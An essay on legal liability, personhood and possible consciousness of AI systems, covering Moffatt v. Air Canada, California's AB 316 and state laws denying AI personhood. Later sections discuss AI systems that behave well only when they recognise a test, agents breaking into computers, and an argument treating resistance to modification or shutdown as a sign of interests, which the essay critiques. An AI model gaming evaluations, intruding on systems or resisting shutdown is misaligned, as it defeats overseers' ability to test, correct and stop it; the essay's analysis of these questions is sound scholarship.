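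However, a developer that is liable for careless statements about politicians could stop its model from discussing them, and users would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' interests don't protect a human who knowingly defames someone. But the law protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures partly so that the public hears more, and that reason seems to apply to some of a model's answers too. Courts could consider this when deciding which safeguards are reasonable.

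Criminal law is harder, because punishing someone for a harm he neither intended nor foresaw is more serious than making him pay for it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They separate three questions, which the law firm Jones Walker summarises as status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). A court can attribute a system's conduct to a company without deciding that the system is a person.

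This approach can apply whether or not AI systems have intentions. Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees are conscious and have intentions. If AI systems developed intentions, the organisations that use them could still be liable on the same principle.

### From companies to an airline's chatbot

Companies show that the law can impose duties on something without a mind. A company can sign contracts, pay damages and receive fines, although nobody thinks it has feelings apart from those of the people in it. But holding it to account depends on those people. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who reviews two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom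 the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for it. The comparison with companies is therefore a better argument for making a deployer name a responsible person than for making the agent a legal person.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who was responsible for what a chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

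Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

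This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It was also an easy case, because Air Canada could have corrected the answer and had received Moffatt's money. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or whether it understood what it was saying.

California has since barred a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

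AB 316 doesn't make defendants automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another company. Suppose a hotel's AI agent books a room on the wrong guest's credit card. The hotel can't escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the card by itself, but it can show that the payment company had mixed up the two guests' details. An injured person still has to prove her case, and the law doesn't give her access to the records she would need.

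### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An article from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, argued in July 2026 that talk of autonomous behaviour can shift blame away from people. The word "autonomous" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An engineer who calls a system autonomous usually means that it can complete a task without a person directing each step. In ethics and politics, an autonomous person chooses her own ends and can answer for them. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineer's sense, and nobody would hold it responsible for breaking a vase.

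The two meanings are easier to confuse with an AI agent, because the agent gives reasons and writes in the first person. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to evade accountability when they describe their systems as going "rogue" or scheming. An opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *論説：AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか*, warns that treating AI as conscious could help companies avoid liability for harmful products.

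Neither shows that companies choose these words for that purpose. Such language can also be the clearest way to describe what happened, since investigators need some word for agents that exchange messages and divide up work. It becomes a problem when it leaves out the people involved. "Agents broke into Hugging Face" omits the company running the agents, whereas "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running" makes it clear who has to explain the break-in.

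This warning also applies to the functional argument, which describes what systems do and may encourage people to treat them as the wrongdoers. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) goes further, arguing that analysing AI as an agent is mostly a dead end for accountability. On that view, the ideal AI would imitate a perfectly ethical person, but nobody could hold it to account. The paper instead treats AI as the outcome of political processes and asks whether those processes were legitimate. This helps with decisions such as how harsh a benefits rule should be, but is less help to someone like Moffatt, who needed to know only that the airline owed him money.

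### Laws that deny consciousness or personhood

Some American states have tried to settle the status of AI. In 2022, Idaho ruled out personhood for artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers land, plants and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient. It would also prevent them from owning property or running companies, and make the people who own, use or develop them responsible for harm.

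AB 316 and the Idaho law could both apply to the same AI agent. The Idaho law prevents the agent from becoming a legal person, so a company can't name it as the party that should pay. The law doesn't require anyone to notify a victim or correct a decision. AB 316 removes a specific defence and doesn't address what the agent is.

A declaration that AI is nonsentient is riskier than either, because it writes an answer to an open scientific question into law. If evidence of AI suffering emerged later, researchers would have to persuade a legislature to change the statute before anyone could act on that evidence in court. Ohio could make owners and developers responsible without the declaration.

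Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, defend something close to such a declaration. They argue that tests can never settle whether a system is conscious, so society should choose to treat AI as non-conscious to protect human rights. They fear that recognising consciousness would lead to rights for AI. If AI had a right to free speech, for example, systems that can write unlimited text could drown out humans in public consultations.

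Their fear is reasonable, but a legislature can deny free speech rights to AI without deciding whether it has an inner life. For example, it could limit automated submissions to a consultation solely because of their number. Naaman and Pasquale also state flatly that the machine can't suffer, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the debate can never be settled. Their position, which they present as a choice of values, works better as a rule about legal rights than as a claim about machines.

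### One wrongful decision, with and without a conscious system

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to administer housing support. The system confuses a tenant with someone of the same name and stops her payment of £900 a month. Her rent is late, so she also has to pay her landlord a £60 fee. The table lists what should happen next and whether that would change if the system were conscious.

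| Duty | Who should fulfil it | What would change if the system were conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the tenant | The council | Nothing. She needs the same notice and the same time to object. |
| Reverse the decision | The council | Nothing. The council controls the payments. |
| Pay her £960 | The council, which may claim some of it back from the developer | Nothing, unless the system had money of its own. |
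| Explain the mistake | The council, using the developer's records | The system might become a kind of witness, but the council would still have to check its account. |

The answers would also be the same if a human officer had confused the two names. Nobody doubts that the officer is conscious, yet the council would still have to notify the tenant, restore her payment, compensate her and explain what happened. It could also discipline the officer, but would still owe the tenant all of this. A conscious system might one day be open to blame in a similar way, which would give the tenant another party to complain about but would not release the council from these duties.

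The answers differ once the council has to decide what to do with the system. Butlin and Lappas list questions that would arise if a system mattered morally for its own sake. Destroying it might be comparable to killing an animal. Training it might resemble brainwashing, or be more like educating a child. It is also unclear what it would mean to switch a system off temporarily, or to copy it and run both copies.

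The council can avoid most of these questions at first by withdrawing the system's authority to stop payments, just as it could take a human officer off a case without harming her. Switching the system off goes further, but is probably a minor step if the council can restart it with nothing lost. Retraining would alter the system and deletion would end it, so whether it is conscious could matter a great deal in both cases. The council could keep a copy of the old version while it decides.

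An emergency leaves less room for this kind of care. If an agent is breaking into other people's computers and its operator can stop it only by switching it off, the operator should do so at once. The police may restrain a violent person even though he is conscious. The possibility that the agent is conscious could still count when the operator decides how to treat it after the attack.

### What people might owe a conscious system

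Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, uses parrots to distinguish who answers for a system from what people may owe it. A society holds its moral agents responsible for their actions, while moral patients are those the agents are responsible for. Parrots take part in the moral life of a household, but they will never take part in human law. If a parrot bites a visitor, the visitor complains to the owner. The owner must answer for the bite and must also treat the parrot decently, and neither duty cancels the other.

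The functional argument deals only with who answers for automated decisions, so it can't show that concern for AI welfare is misplaced. Long, Sebo and colleagues devoted *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) to that concern, which might be urgent. Butlin and Lappas point out that conscious systems would probably be easy to copy, so developers could create very large numbers of beings that suffer. Schneider, in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, doubts that today's chatbots are conscious, but worries more about systems that use living human neurons grown on a chip or closely imitate the brain. If people built systems that could suffer and failed to notice, they might create "suffering on an industrial scale".

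The chance that a system is conscious matters directly for rules meant to protect the system itself. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade, though he warned against taking the number too seriously. In 2026, Shiller and colleagues used a model to estimate the chance for current language models at 8%. Chances of this size justify some precautions, just as people insure their houses against much smaller risks. But the precautions should require few resources at first, because the estimates are uncertain and, as Butlin and Lappas warn, efforts to help systems that feel nothing could divert resources from people.

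The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose position Prestes summarises, warns that people may see consciousness in a system that only imitates it, or may wrongly rule it out for every future system. A legislature can guard against both errors by writing separate rules. The council's duty to repay the tenant can take effect now, while rules on deleting or retraining systems remain open to revision as the science develops.

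### Behaviour that imitates or changes under test

Imitation is a serious problem in testing for consciousness. Language models learn from human writing, so they can describe pain and fear whether or not they feel either. A system's statement that it suffers is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Imitation is a smaller problem for most rules about decisions. If an agent imitating a booking clerk cancels a passenger's seat, she still loses it. But regulators also use behaviour in tests to predict behaviour in use, and that prediction fails if a system acts differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one real task out of 1,000. If it behaved the same way in tests, its chance of completing 10,000 of them without a violation would be only about one in 22,000, so a clean record would be very reassuring. If it recognises tests and behaves well only in them,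 it will pass every time, and its clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Duties based on behaviour therefore have to cover what a system does after its release. The developer or deployer has to monitor real use, and limits such as those on trading orders have to block any action that would exceed them. Prestes suggests checking whether small changes in the wording of a question alter a system's apparently principled judgements. This check would catch a system whose principles are shallow, but not one that can detect testing.

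### The same premise in an argument for AI rights

Farzulla (2025), in *From Consent to Consideration*, also considers consciousness a red herring but reaches a very different conclusion. He argues that people may not legitimately rule a system without its consent if the system is vulnerable to harm and prefers to avoid it, directs its own actions, learns from experience and builds a model of the world from several kinds of input. These criteria are all functional, so he doesn't need a test for consciousness either.

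His signs of vulnerability include seeking resources and resisting modification or shutdown. A safety engineer seeing the same behaviour would want to limit the system's access and make sure someone could switch it off. Even if the two agreed on everything the system does, they would disagree about whether its behaviour shows that it has interests of its own or only that it is dangerous, and more observation may not settle that. He suggests checking whether a system shows the same preferences when nobody is watching, since a strategic performer would not. But consistency is a poor test of whether a system has interests, because a thermostat also behaves the same way unobserved and most people don't.

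Farzulla also proposes a formula for how legitimate a decision is:

Legitimacy = sum of (stake × share of power) ÷ sum of stakes

A party's stake is the difference between the best and worst outcomes for its wellbeing. Suppose a developer with a stake of 20 decides alone whether to shut down a system, its users have a stake of 30, and the system has a stake of 50. The decision's legitimacy is the developer's share of the total stake, which is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. If the system has no stake, the legitimacy rises to 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. The result therefore depends on whether the system has any wellbeing to lose, and many philosophers would say it has none unless it is conscious. So the formula brings back the question of machine consciousness, which it was meant to avoid.

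Another flaw in the formula is that it gives a legitimacy of 0.5 whether two people with equal stakes share power equally or one of them holds it all. Farzulla says his moral argument doesn't depend on the formula.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses functional criteria to argue for limited legal personhood for AI. It says that corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without being conscious, so a lack of consciousness need not exclude AI. That is correct, and it shows that lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person, but it doesn't show that they should.

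The change could harm the tenant. If the council's system became a legal person and took over the council's liability, she would have to claim her £960 from a defendant with no money. Lawmakers could require the system to have a fund or insurance, and keep the council liable as well. She would then be better protected than before, but lawmakers could give her the same protection without making the system a person, by requiring the council to insure itself.
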